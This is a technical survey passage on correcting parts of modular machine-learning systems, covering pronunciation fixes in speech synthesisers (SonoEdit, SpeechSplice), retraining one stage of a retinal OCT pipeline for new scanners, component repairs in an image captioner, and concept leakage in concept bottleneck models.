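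Eleven v3 was the next model to accept the tags, and developers could use it from 20 August 2025 (ElevenLabs, *Changelog*, 2025). An undated version of ElevenLabs' *Pronunciation dictionaries* lists only Flash v2 and v3 as accepting the tags, so it was written after v3's release and probably before v4's. ElevenLabs launched Eleven v4 and the faster v4 Turbo on 28 September 2026. The founders' announcement, *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026), says that custom pronunciations now "behave more reliably". A later, also undated version of *Pronunciation dictionaries* adds both v4 models and says that v3 and v4 accept phonemes in languages other than English. All other models ignore the tag and use their default pronunciation.

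ElevenLabs' *Best practices* says that phoneme tags work only with Flash v2. The guide also covers v4, so it dates from about the v4 launch or later, but the sentence about tags comes under a heading about v2 models and may mean only that no other v2 model accepts them. For v4, the guide recommends writing the name in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) between slashes. It warns that results still vary by voice and phrase, and suggests generating the speech more than once and choosing the best version. A conventional back end would not need repeated attempts, because it determines the pronunciation from the phonemes alone.

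Users whose model doesn't accept phonemes can respell the word. ElevenLabs's guide gives the example of an entry that replaces "Claughton" with "Cloffton" before the text reaches the model. This works with any model, but it takes trial and error because users have to guess how the model will pronounce the new spelling. The guide also suggests adding capital letters, such as "trapezIi" to stress the end of "trapezii". Matching is case-sensitive, and if two entries match, only the first applies.

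Other companies have added phoneme input to their recent voices. Google Cloud's *Cloud TTS release notes* report that its Chirp 3 HD voices began to accept phoneme tags on 17 October 2025. Deepgram added IPA overrides in English and Spanish on 4 May 2026, according to *Aura-2 Voice Controls* (2026), which uses the drug name dupilumab as its example. Customers who use a voice through an intermediary may still not get the feature. In October 2025, Twilio, which connects phone calls to other companies' voices, passed phoneme tags to ElevenLabs only for US English, according to its *ConversationRelay now supports SSML tags to fine-tune speech* (2025).

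So a vendor that controls the training can restore the ability to correct pronunciation with phonemes, at least approximately. Someone with a finished model that doesn't respond to phoneme input needs another method, and researchers proposed two in 2026. SonoEdit changes the model's weights, and SpeechSplice changes its internal state while it runs.

### SonoEdit: finding the layers to change

Singh and colleagues, three of whom work at the company Smallest AI, tested SonoEdit mainly on Orpheus-TTS. This synthesiser is built on a version of Meta's Llama language model with about three billion parameters and 28 layers. It produces seven audio tokens for each short slice of sound. The first, coarse token largely determines which speech sound the listener hears, and the other six add detail such as pitch. Singh and colleagues work only with the coarse token.

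To find the layers that matter for pronunciation, they adapted causal tracing, a technique from research on language models. They first run the model normally and save the internal state at every layer. They then add noise to the input, which makes the correct coarse token less probable. Finally they repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved state at one layer, ℓ. The effect of that layer is

impact(ℓ) = P(correct token, with layer ℓ restored) − P(correct token, with noise only).

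Layers 15 to 21 had the largest average effect, 0.71, compared with 0.14 for layers 1 to 7. A simple classifier could also identify the phoneme from the state of layers 15 to 21 with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for layers 1 to 7. The best evidence is that editing layers 15 to 21 left 2.8% of the target words wrong, while editing layers 1 to 7 left 41.2% wrong. Editing the last seven layers left 6.5% wrong and made the speech sound noticeably worse.

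### The null-space edit

Within a layer, the model multiplies a vector k, which represents its current state, by a matrix of weights W, and passes on the result, Wk. Let k\* be the vector at the point where the model is about to choose the wrong sound, and v\* the result that would lead to the right one. The edit adds a matrix ΔW to the weights such that

(W + ΔW)k\* = v\*.

The amount missing from the present result is r = v\* − Wk\*. A rank-one matrix, which is the product of two vectors, is enough to supply it:

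ΔW = r uᵀ.

For any state k, this matrix adds r multiplied by uᵀk, which depends on how far k points in the direction of u. A good u has uᵀk\* = 1, so that the faulty word gets exactly the missing amount. It also has uᵀk = 0 for every k that occurs in ordinary speech, so that nothing else changes.

To find one, Singh and colleagues collect the vectors k that arise when the model processes LibriTTS, a large set of audiobook recordings. They compute the main directions in which these vectors point and place them in the columns of a matrix U. The matrix

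P = I − UUᵀ

(where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged) removes from any vector the part that lies along those directions. What remains of the faulty word's vector, Pk\*, lies in the null space, the set of directions that ordinary speech hardly uses. Scaling it so that uᵀk\* = 1 gives u = Pk\* / (k\*ᵀPk\*), and so

ΔW = (v\* − Wk\*)(Pk\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀPk\*).

For an ordinary k, Pk is close to zero, and so is the change ΔWk.

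In a made-up example with two-number vectors and a single output, ordinary speech produces k = (1, 0) and the faulty word produces k\* = (3, 1). With weights W = (2, 0), the outputs are 2 and 6, but the output for the faulty word should be 10. The smallest weight change that adds the missing 4 is (1.2, 0.4), since 3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 4, but it also raises the output for ordinary speech from 2 to 3.2. The null-space edit, (0, 4), also adds 4 to the output for the faulty word but leaves the output for ordinary speech at 2.

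The null-space edit in this example is about three times as large as the smallest edit, because only a small part of k\* lies outside the directions of ordinary speech. If k\* lay entirely within those directions, the formula would divide by zero and no null-space edit would exist.

The method still needs an example of the right pronunciation to find v\*. For well-documented words, Singh and colleagues wrote them in IPA and had a phoneme-based synthesiser pronounce them. For others, they recorded native speakers. Someone therefore has to know the phonemes or make a recording, but only once per word.

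### How well the edit works

The test used 300 proper nouns, 50 in each of six languages, and ten sentences for each noun. In the table, target error is the word error rate on these nouns, and general error is the word error rate on unrelated sentences. Voice similarity compares the speaker's voice before and after the change, and a program estimated sound quality on a scale of 1 to 5. LoRA is a form of further training that needs less computation because it adjusts a small set of added parameters. ROME is a rank-one edit that other researchers designed to change facts in language models, and it has no null-space constraint.

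| Method | Target error | General error | Voice similarity | Sound quality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.4% | 3.12% | 1.00 | 4.21 | – |
| Full further training | 2.1% | 18.45% | 0.82 | 3.45 | hours |
| LoRA | 4.5% | 5.12% | 0.91 | 3.98 | minutes |
| ROME | 8.2% | 12.30% | 0.76 | 2.80 | seconds |
| SonoEdit | 2.8% | 3.15% | 0.99 | 4.18 | seconds |
| SonoEdit without the constraint | 2.5% | 9.84% | 0.87 | 3.52 | – |

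Full fine-tuning fixed slightly more of the names than SonoEdit did, but the model made about six times as many errors on everything else. The last row, which is SonoEdit without the constraint, is the most informative. Removing the constraint tripled the general error but hardly changed the target error.

The original error of 86.4% is high because Singh and colleagues chose names that the model got wrong more than 80% of the time. Three human raters found fewer errors in the original model and a smaller improvement after the edit, judging 42% of the words correct before it and 91% after. In unfamiliar contexts the share of correct words rose from 38% to 88%, which suggests that the edit generalises to new sentences.

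Singh and colleagues describe the edit as "provably preserving" other behaviour. The proof covers only the speech whose vectors they collected, and only approximately, because U contains only the main directions. They acknowledge that the protection could weaken if users' texts differ from the audiobooks. They also measure the general error on unrelated sentences, so it wouldn't show whether fixing Wojcik had damaged the pronunciation of a similar name such as Wojcicki, whose vector may point in much the same direction.

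The effect of many edits at once is unknown. Each edit uses some of the directions that ordinary speech leaves free, and later edits have to avoid disturbing earlier ones. Singh and colleagues say the free directions might run out. A pronunciation dictionary, by contrast, can hold a hundred thousand entries that don't affect one another. Singh and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for systematic faults such as a biased accent, and working only with the coarse token may miss errors smaller than a phoneme.

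### SpeechSplice: replacing a word's internal state

SpeechSplice does not change the model's weights. Kurihara and colleagues tested it most thoroughly on T5Gemma-TTS, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the text into a sequence of vectors called hidden states, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The decoder then produces the audio tokens, using the encoder's output at each step through cross-attention.

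Japanese shows how the method works. The two characters for "today" have an everyday reading, kyō, and a formal one, konnichi. Suppose the synthesiser picks the wrong one. The user writes the sentence a second time with the word in katakana, a script that spells out sounds. The encoder processes both versions, and the program cuts the word's hidden states out of the second and puts them in place of the word's states in the first:

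new sequence = (original states before the word, respelled states of the word, original states after it).

The decoder works from this sequence as usual. If the respelling has more tokens than the original word, the sequence becomes longer. The change is an override, although a program could store the respelling and reuse it whenever the word occurs.

Kurihara and colleagues asked 20 native speakers each of English, Japanese and Chinese to compare pairs of clips, one with the replacement and one without, and say which contained a displayed name, or answer "neither". Listeners chose the clip with the replacement in 99.4% of English judgements, 98.6% of Japanese and 100% of Chinese. In a separate listening study, naturalness did not differ significantly.

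All three tests swapped one name for another, so these percentages are weaker evidence about correcting mispronunciations than they seem. A fourth test, in Japanese only, used real misreadings in 50 sentences, of words such as numerals, place names and rare surnames. Listeners chose the corrected clip in 493 of 500 judgements. Twelve of the 50 words were place names and surnames that Kurihara and colleagues had included after checking automatically that the correction worked, which will have raised the score a little. On a separate set of 160 difficult Japanese sentences, the original system misread 45, and the replacement corrected all 45 according to automatic scoring.

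The evidence for English is much weaker. Kurihara and colleagues tried 300 pairs that are spelled the same and differ only in the intended reading. The share of words that matched the intended reading was 1% without the replacement and 2% with it, which is no detectable gain. By the same strict measure, the Japanese share rose from 20% to 38%. This may be partly because katakana specifies a sound almost exactly and English spelling doesn't.

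The user has to respell the word anyway, so it would be simpler to have the system read the respelled sentence aloud. To check their scoring software, Kurihara and colleagues synthesised 160 Japanese sentences with the intended reading and 160 with a competing one, and the software detected the expected reading in 317 of the 320. So respelling alone seems to work very well in Japanese. The replacement might still preserve the rest of the sentence better, because the surrounding states come from the normal spelling, but their comparisons don't include plain respelling in the same system.

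Kurihara and colleagues compared SpeechSplice with weight edits in an appendix. On 300 Japanese sentences, ROME and MEMIT, a related method for making many edits, never produced the target reading. Adding the target name in brackets after the original one worked in 51.67% of cases, and SpeechSplice worked in 98.67%. These results are only weak evidence against SonoEdit, because the task was again to make the system say a different name from the one in the text. An automatic G2P front end also scored zero, because it converted the name as written. Kurihara and colleagues didn't test SonoEdit, and they edited the text encoder of T5Gemma-TTS, whereas Singh and colleagues edited a model without a separate encoder. In that model, ROME fixed most of the names but caused damage elsewhere.

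### A state has to be read to be a handle

Kurihara and colleagues repeated the replacement in ten public synthesisers. Five have an encoder and a decoder that receives the encoder's output through cross-attention. The other five put the text and the audio tokens in one sequence, with no separate encoder. In every layer of these models, each audio token can draw on the text through self-attention.

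For each system, they counted in how many of 300 sentences the replacement brought the word's phonemes closer to the target. They scored this with a phoneme recogniser and counted sentences with no change as failures, so these figures are far lower than the listeners' scores. The table shows the English results for replacement at or near the end of the text-processing layers, and for the best of the five depths they tried.

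| System | How it reads the text | Late replacement | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-AudioDiT | Cross-attention | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| SpeechT5 | Cross-attention | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| T5Gemma-TTS | Cross-attention | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| CSM-1B | Shared sequence | 27.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-TTS | Shared sequence | 13.7% | 15.0% |
| Llasa-3B | Shared sequence | 13.3% | 51.3% |
| Bark | Shared sequence | 4.0% | 49.7% |
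| XTTS-v2 | Shared sequence | 2.7% | 54.7% |

With late replacement, the two groups didn't overlap in any language. In another test with two names in each sentence, the shared-sequence systems never produced the new name, though most of them pronounced the original names reliably.

In T5Gemma-TTS, the decoder gets its information about the word from the encoder's final output, so a change there affects the speech. Kurihara and colleagues confirmed this by blocking the decoder's cross-attention to the word's position, which made the speech with and without the replacement practically identical. In a shared-sequence system, the audio tokens read the original word in every layer before a late replacement takes effect, and only the last layer reads the new state, so the original word still influences the speech. An earlier replacement also changes what all the following layers read, which is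 why it worked much better in four of the five systems.

This probably also explains how SonoEdit can succeed in the later half of a shared-sequence model. Its edit acts on the vectors from which the model predicts the next audio token, so it doesn't depend on the audio tokens attending to corrected text.

A replacement also works only if the system encodes the original and target words differently. SpeechT5's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, was made only for English. It gave both words in every Japanese and Chinese pair identical codes, so swapping their states could not change anything. The list of object labels that lacked "overturned lorry" had the same defect.

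None of the depths that Kurihara and colleagues tried worked well in Qwen3-TTS, so that model doesn't fit the explanation. They also have no rule for predicting the best depth in the other models, where it ranged from the first layer to the ninth. An engineer with a new shared-sequence model would have to try several layers and listen to the results.

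## Two vision pipelines: retinal scans and image captions

The speech repairs described so far mostly changed how a system handled particular words, but some faults are much broader. When a hospital buys a new scanner, for example, every image it produces may look different from those used to train the software. If the software is modular, engineers can try to retrain only the affected part. Two studies from the 2010s tested repairs to single parts of a vision system. Retraining one part of an eye-scan system removed almost all of the fault, but repairing one part of a photo-captioning system sometimes didn't improve the caption and occasionally made it worse.

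### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional image of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London developed to read these scans. The system recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

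The first network, g, assigns each point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and image artefacts. The second network, f, computes the referral from the resulting tissue map, c. To train g, eye specialists outlined the tissues by hand in about 3 of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, which took as much work as marking about 21 complete scans. The trained g then produced maps for 14,884 scans, and f learned from these maps and the correct referrals.

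On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight human experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases on the same scans. De Fauw and colleagues also trained an end-to-end network on the same 14,884 scans without the map. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so using the map did not reduce accuracy here.

### Retraining one network for a new scanner

All these scans came from one type of Topcon scanner. When De Fauw and colleagues gave the system scans of 116 patients from a different type, the Heidelberg Spectralis, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The first network was labelling unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of the retina. Anyone who knew the anatomy could see that the maps were wrong. The system's five separately trained copies of g also produced widely different maps of the same scan, which provided an automatic warning sign.

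Specialists then marked 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans, and the team retrained g on the old and new scans together. They gave g a short entry branch for each scanner so that it could convert both kinds of image to a common form. They left f unchanged. The error rate on the 116 patients fell to 3.4%, or four wrong referrals. Five specialists who also had photographs of the retina and clinical notes made between two and four errors each on the same patients.

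A smaller trial used 61 scans from a third type of scanner, the Zeiss Cirrus. The original system made ten errors (16.4%), and retraining g with six hand-marked scans reduced this to six (9.8%). These numbers are small, so the trial is only weak evidence that a handful of scans can be enough for retraining.

The fault stayed within one stage because a scanner changes how tissue looks but not what it means for the patient. The correct map of an eye is the same whichever machine scanned it, so f had nothing new to learn. f also receives only a class for each point, without the original brightness values, so little of the scanner's characteristic look can reach it. The team therefore needed no new referral labels for the Spectralis.

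This repair took specialists' time and a full training run, so it was much larger than changing a line in a pronunciation dictionary. But its side effects are easy to contain, because a hospital could keep the original g for its Topcon scans and use the new one only for the Spectralis. De Fauw and colleagues didn't retrain the end-to-end network for the new scanner, so nobody knows how many labelled scans that would have taken, or exactly how many the map saved.

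The map also limits what f can learn. De Fauw and colleagues point out that it allows only one label per point and can't record gradual features such as inflammation, which may matter for other diseases. If a disease shows only in such features, correcting the map won't help. *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* compared two ways to prepare OCT images for a classifier and found a related problem. Replacing each retinal layer with a flat colour discarded detail and worked less well than drawing boundaries between the layers. Keeping the detail presumably also exposes the classifier to more of the scanner's effect on the image's appearance.

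### Scanner changes without a tissue map

Later researchers have adapted classifiers to new scanners without a map. Tu, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained a network to tell whether the fovea, the centre of the retina, had developed normally. They used labelled scans from one scanner and unlabelled scans from another. A small additional network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the classifier's internal features which scanner an image came from. The feature-producing part of the network learns to minimise

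L = Lc − λLd,

where Lc is the classification error on the labelled scans, Ld is the discriminator's error, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the discriminator does badly, so training favours features that look the same for both scanners. The people who designed the tissue map chose a representation that doesn't depend on the scanner, and here the network has to learn one.

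Accuracy across the validation sets ranged from 87.75% to 96.06%, and the best model achieved the highest figure on a handheld scanner for which it had no labels. This method needs no hand-marked slices from the new scanner, which is an advantage for rare diseases. The task was simpler than De Fauw's, with two possible answers instead of four, so the error rates aren't comparable. The method also has no readable map in which a doctor could spot a fault, and it retrains the whole classifier.

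Another approach is to start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from many unlabelled images. In *MIRAGE*, Morano, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) trained one on 261,184 sets of retinal images. Each set included an automatically generated map of the retinal layers, so the named layers served as a training signal, much as phonemes did for some speech recognisers. For each diagnostic task, the team froze the network and trained only a final layer added to it.

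When they trained this final layer on one collection of scans and tested it on another, MIRAGE beat a network pretrained on ordinary photographs by 2.26 and 4.74 percentage points on a standard measure of accuracy. But it did worse than competing models on a collection of scans from diabetic patients, who had supplied less than 2% of its training scans. Larger models aren't reliably better either. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that a retinal model with 303 million parameters outperformed compact general-purpose models only in grading diabetic eye disease.

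Tissue maps still depend on the scanner. *AA-OCTSeg* (November 2026) describes differences between scanners as one of the main difficulties in segmenting retinal scans, and notes that labelled scans from different machines remain scarce.

### Repairing an image captioner by hand

In the eye-scan system, the faulty part was obvious. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system in which it wasn't. The system wrote captions for photographs in three steps:

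1. A visual detector listed words that might describe the image, with a score for each. It knew only the 1,000 most common words in the training captions.
2. A language model combined these words into 500 likely captions without seeing the image.
3. A reranker compared the captions with the image and chose the best match.

Nushi and colleagues wanted to know which part of the captioning system was most worth improving. Building better parts would have taken months, so they paid online workers to correct the parts' outputs by hand for 1,000 images. For the detector, workers added and removed objects and activities. For the language model, they marked captions that made no sense or were badly worded, which the program then removed. For the reranker, they picked the best of its top ten captions. The system then ran its remaining steps on the corrected values instead of its own, and other workers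 judged the final captions.

| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

The designers had expected improvements to the detector to help most, but repairing the reranker helped more. All the repairs and evaluations cost $1,850, which is cheap for learning where to spend months of engineering. However, the measured gains are what nearly perfect components would achieve, and a realistic improvement would gain less.

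Correcting the activities didn't help. The fall from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven images in a thousand and could be chance, but individual cases show what went wrong. Given a corrected list of activities, the language model could still produce captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another image, the detector had correctly listed a horse, but the scene was so unusual that none of the language model's captions described it. A third caption left out a guitar because the word wasn't among the detector's 1,000, so workers couldn't enter the right value. The reranker also had limits, since for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among its top ten.

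Some corrections made the caption worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the computer, the language model produced a caption about a person instead, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses.

On average, the parts interfered with each other less than these examples suggest. Repairing each part alone raised the share of satisfactory captions by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5. Repairing all three together raised it by 29.1 points.

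The language model's repairs could also be kept after the experiment and applied widely. Workers had marked the faulty phrases in bad captions, and a filter built from their answers for 1,000 images removed 16.1% of the top captions for a set of 40,504 images. This figure doesn't show whether the replacement captions were better.

### Why a better part can make the whole worse

Nushi and colleagues explain that correcting an earlier part of a system can cause new failures, because engineers may have tuned a later part to suppress the earlier part's errors. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues had described this problem from their experience at Google. They call it entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model trained on several inputs weights each one based on the others, so changing one input can make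 all the weights unsuitable.

Suppose one part of a system estimates distances and always reports 2 metres too little. A later part trained on these estimates learns f(c) = c + 2, so the final answers are right. If an engineer then corrects the first part, every final answer is 2 metres too large until someone retrains the later part. Sculley and colleagues warn of such cases, where a silent correction to a badly calibrated input disrupts the model that uses it. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old input until engineers have tested the new one, which means maintaining both.

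Engineers sometimes create such dependencies deliberately. When a model almost suits a new task, they may train a second model to correct its outputs, and perhaps a third to correct the second. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. It can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. A patch left in place to compensate for an upstream fault therefore makes the fault harder to repair later.

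Adaptation to earlier errors doesn't explain every failure in the captioner. The language model mishandled the teddy bear because it assigned unusual scenes a low probability, and it would probably have done so regardless of the detector's usual errors. In such cases, retraining on corrected word lists may not be enough.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse, even after engineers retrain the later parts. Their system used two cameras to find cars and pedestrians. Its first part estimated disparity, the shift of an object between the two images, from which the system calculated distance. Changing how they trained this part reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But after retraining, the accuracy score of one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75. Average error was the wrong measure for this use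 because the new disparity estimates were better for nearby objects but worse for distant ones, and most cars were far away.

The pedestrian detector failed for a different reason. Its score fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new estimates, even though Wu and colleagues scored it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, where those estimates were better. It had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes the new estimates made noisier, and this apparently made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the detector trained only on nearby pedestrians, the new estimates raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20, which was still no better than the original 34.42.

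The car detector scored 68.06 with perfect disparities, so a complete correction would have helped greatly, even though a partial one did slight harm. Because Nushi and colleagues' hand-made repairs were close to complete, realistic improvements to one part may harm the whole system more often than their experiment suggests.

### Conditions for a contained repair

The eye-scan system could have had the same problem. Its second network learned from maps that the first network produced, not maps drawn by specialists, so it may have adapted to the first network's mistakes. Replacing the first network with a much more accurate one for the original Topcon scans might make the referrals worse until the second network was retrained. De Fauw and colleagues didn't test this.

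A later part of a system is more likely to make good use of a corrected value if it resembles the values in that part's training data. This made correcting the retinal system easier than correcting the captioner. The new scanner had produced maps unlike any in f's training data, and retraining g made them typical again. But workers who corrected the captioner's word lists often replaced a typical list with an accurate but unusual one.

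The tissue map also conveyed more than the captioner's list of words. The map contained enough information for f to match an end-to-end network, but the list didn't record who was doing what to whom, and the language model had no access to the image. The scanner had disturbed only one stage of the retinal pipeline, whereas all three parts of the captioner made mistakes on ordinary images.

### Finding the part at fault

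When several parts make mistakes, it can be hard to tell which one caused a particular error. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had listed the word with a low score of 0.57, the language model had put it into an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Correcting any of the three steps might have removed the blender. Nushi and colleagues' method measures how much each repair improves the result, without having to assign blame, since the part most worth repairing may not be the one that made the first mistake.

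Hand-made repairs require people, so researchers have looked for automatic methods. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, tested a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which an object detector passes signs and signals to five specialised classifiers. Their program adds fog, snow or noise to an image and checks whether each part's output stays consistent with its output for the clean image. Fog, for instance, shouldn't make new objects appear. The score of part i is

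FCᵢ = (failed runs in which part i was inconsistent) / (all failed runs),

which the program then divides by the sum of all parts' scores. In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10, so an engineer would probably begin with the detector.

This method needs no correct answers, but it assigns no blame to a part that makes the same error with and without fog. Chowdhury and D'Souza also warn against blaming the first part that fails a check, because an earlier part may have made a subtle error that the checks missed. Their scores show which parts fail when the system fails, but those parts may not have caused the failure.

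The problem is even harder in multi-agent systems, where several language models divide a task and pass text to one another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test on failure logs from 127 such systems. The best automatic method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases but found the decisive step in only 14.2%. Having every intermediate message in readable language was not enough to find the one that mattered.

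Newer methods define the decisive step by the effect of correcting it, much as Nushi and colleagues did for whole parts. *DCFA* (2026) defines it as the step whose correction would rescue the result or, if no single correction would, the step whose correction would most reduce the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how errors spread to select suspect steps, then checks them by considering what would have happened if they had been corrected. It reports the best accuracy so far at finding the decisive step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that success depends on how the log is organised as well as on the model that reads it.

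Some failures may have no single decisive step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises earlier tests for assuming that each failure has a single cause, and offers a benchmark in which experts can attribute the same failure in several ways. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions. In such a case, an engineer couldn't find a faulty step even with better records, and would have to change how the agents work together.

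## Concept bottleneck models: overriding a named concept

In the retinal system, the second network received only the tissue map, so retraining the first network was enough to correct the referrals for a new scanner. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned this design into a general method for building image classifiers. One stage, g, predicts a list of human-labelled concepts, such as "bone spur", and a later stage, f, computes the answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues were mainly interested in overriding the predicted concepts.

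A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for units that disagree with the concept labels. Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using a set of 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to classify birds into 200 species using a set of 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

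### Three ways to train the two stages

In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels while g separately learns to predict them. When the finished model runs, f receives g's predictions, which it has never seen before. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so it can adapt to g's usual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

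L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ),

where L_Y is the penalty for a wrong answer, L_C is the penalty for a wrong value of concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network whose units needn't match their names. A very large λ amounts to sequential training.

The table shows the errors before anyone corrects a concept. The knee error is a root mean square error, measured in grades.

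| Training | Knee error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary end-to-end network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy in grading knees, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. It reduced accuracy on birds by at least 2.4 percentage points.

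### Correcting two concepts out of ten

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two concepts cut the error on the knee task from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independently trained model did slightly worse than the others, but it did best with all ten concepts corrected because its final predictor, f, had been trained on true concept values.

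The exception was a joint model with λ = 0.01, where replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly raised the error. Training had given the concept labels so little weight that the units did not match their names well.

There was a similar conflict between accuracy and correctability on the bird task. The joint model had the lowest error of the three, but corrections didn't improve it. Its f received raw scores, which have no natural value for "yes", so Koh and colleagues recorded a "yes" by entering a score near the top of the range seen in training. When they gave f probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

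A developer can't judge from accuracy alone whether corrections will work. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small nonlinear network in the knee model's f with a linear formula, the answers and concepts were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped less, for reasons they couldn't explain.

### How a true correction can spoil a right answer

Suppose a knee model has only one concept, "bone spur", and half of the knees with a spur have severe arthritis and half have moderate arthritis. The true spur label can't separate the two groups. But joint training rewards correct grades, so g may learn to score the spur 0.7 in severe cases and 0.9 in moderate ones, while f learns to map 0.7 to severe and 0.9 or more to moderate. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate.

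A radiologist now sees the 0.7 on a severe case, is certain there is a spur, and sets the score to 1. The answer changes from severe to moderate. The new score is correct, but it erases the information about severity that f had been using.

This is leakage through the named layer. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

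where ĉ is the score, c is its yes-or-no value, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. For knees with a spur, the yes-or-no value leaves one bit of uncertainty and the score leaves none, so one bit leaks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) adds a second kind, in which the score for one concept also reveals the value of another.

### The evidence for leakage

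In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained knee models with one concept at a time. A predictor given the true value of that concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had lower errors, between 0.44 and 0.50, so their single unit must have carried much more information than the concept. Independent and sequential models had errors fairly close to those of the predictor given the true value, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only safe choice.

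Separate training still doesn't prevent all leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but they had removed every four and five from the data, so the true concept labels were always "no". A model that used only those labels would be right 50% of the time. With sequential training, the model was right 69% of the time, because the predicted probability of "four" depends on how much a digit resembles a four, which is a clue to which digit it is.

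*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) describes training four models on shuffled concept labels, which makes the concept names meaningless. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than guessing. Three of the models stayed at or near that level. The fourth, a "label-free" model, was almost as accurate as with the true labels. This type of model gets its concepts from a language model instead of human labellers. Its accuracy fell sharply when it was given all the true concepts, while the other three models improved.

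### Attempts to stop it

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer, rounding lowered accuracy to about 50%, as it should have. Researchers disagree about whether any leakage remains. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines leakage in a way that rules it out for rounded concepts that the model learned separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the image.

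Rounding also discards information that f needs if the concept list is incomplete. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez therefore kept the rounded concepts in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) and added a side channel, a separate path for information the list leaves out. They also had the model predict the concepts one after another, so that correcting one can influence the others. The side channel improves accuracy but makes corrections less effective, according to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). The reason, which Koh and colleagues had anticipated, is that the side channel may carry information about the concept a person is trying to correct.

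Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty during training instead. With X for the image, Z for the network's internal features, C for the concepts and Y for the answer, training aims to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The last term penalises concept scores for carrying details of the image, and the second rewards them for being useful. (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a similar penalty for each concept's unit separately.)

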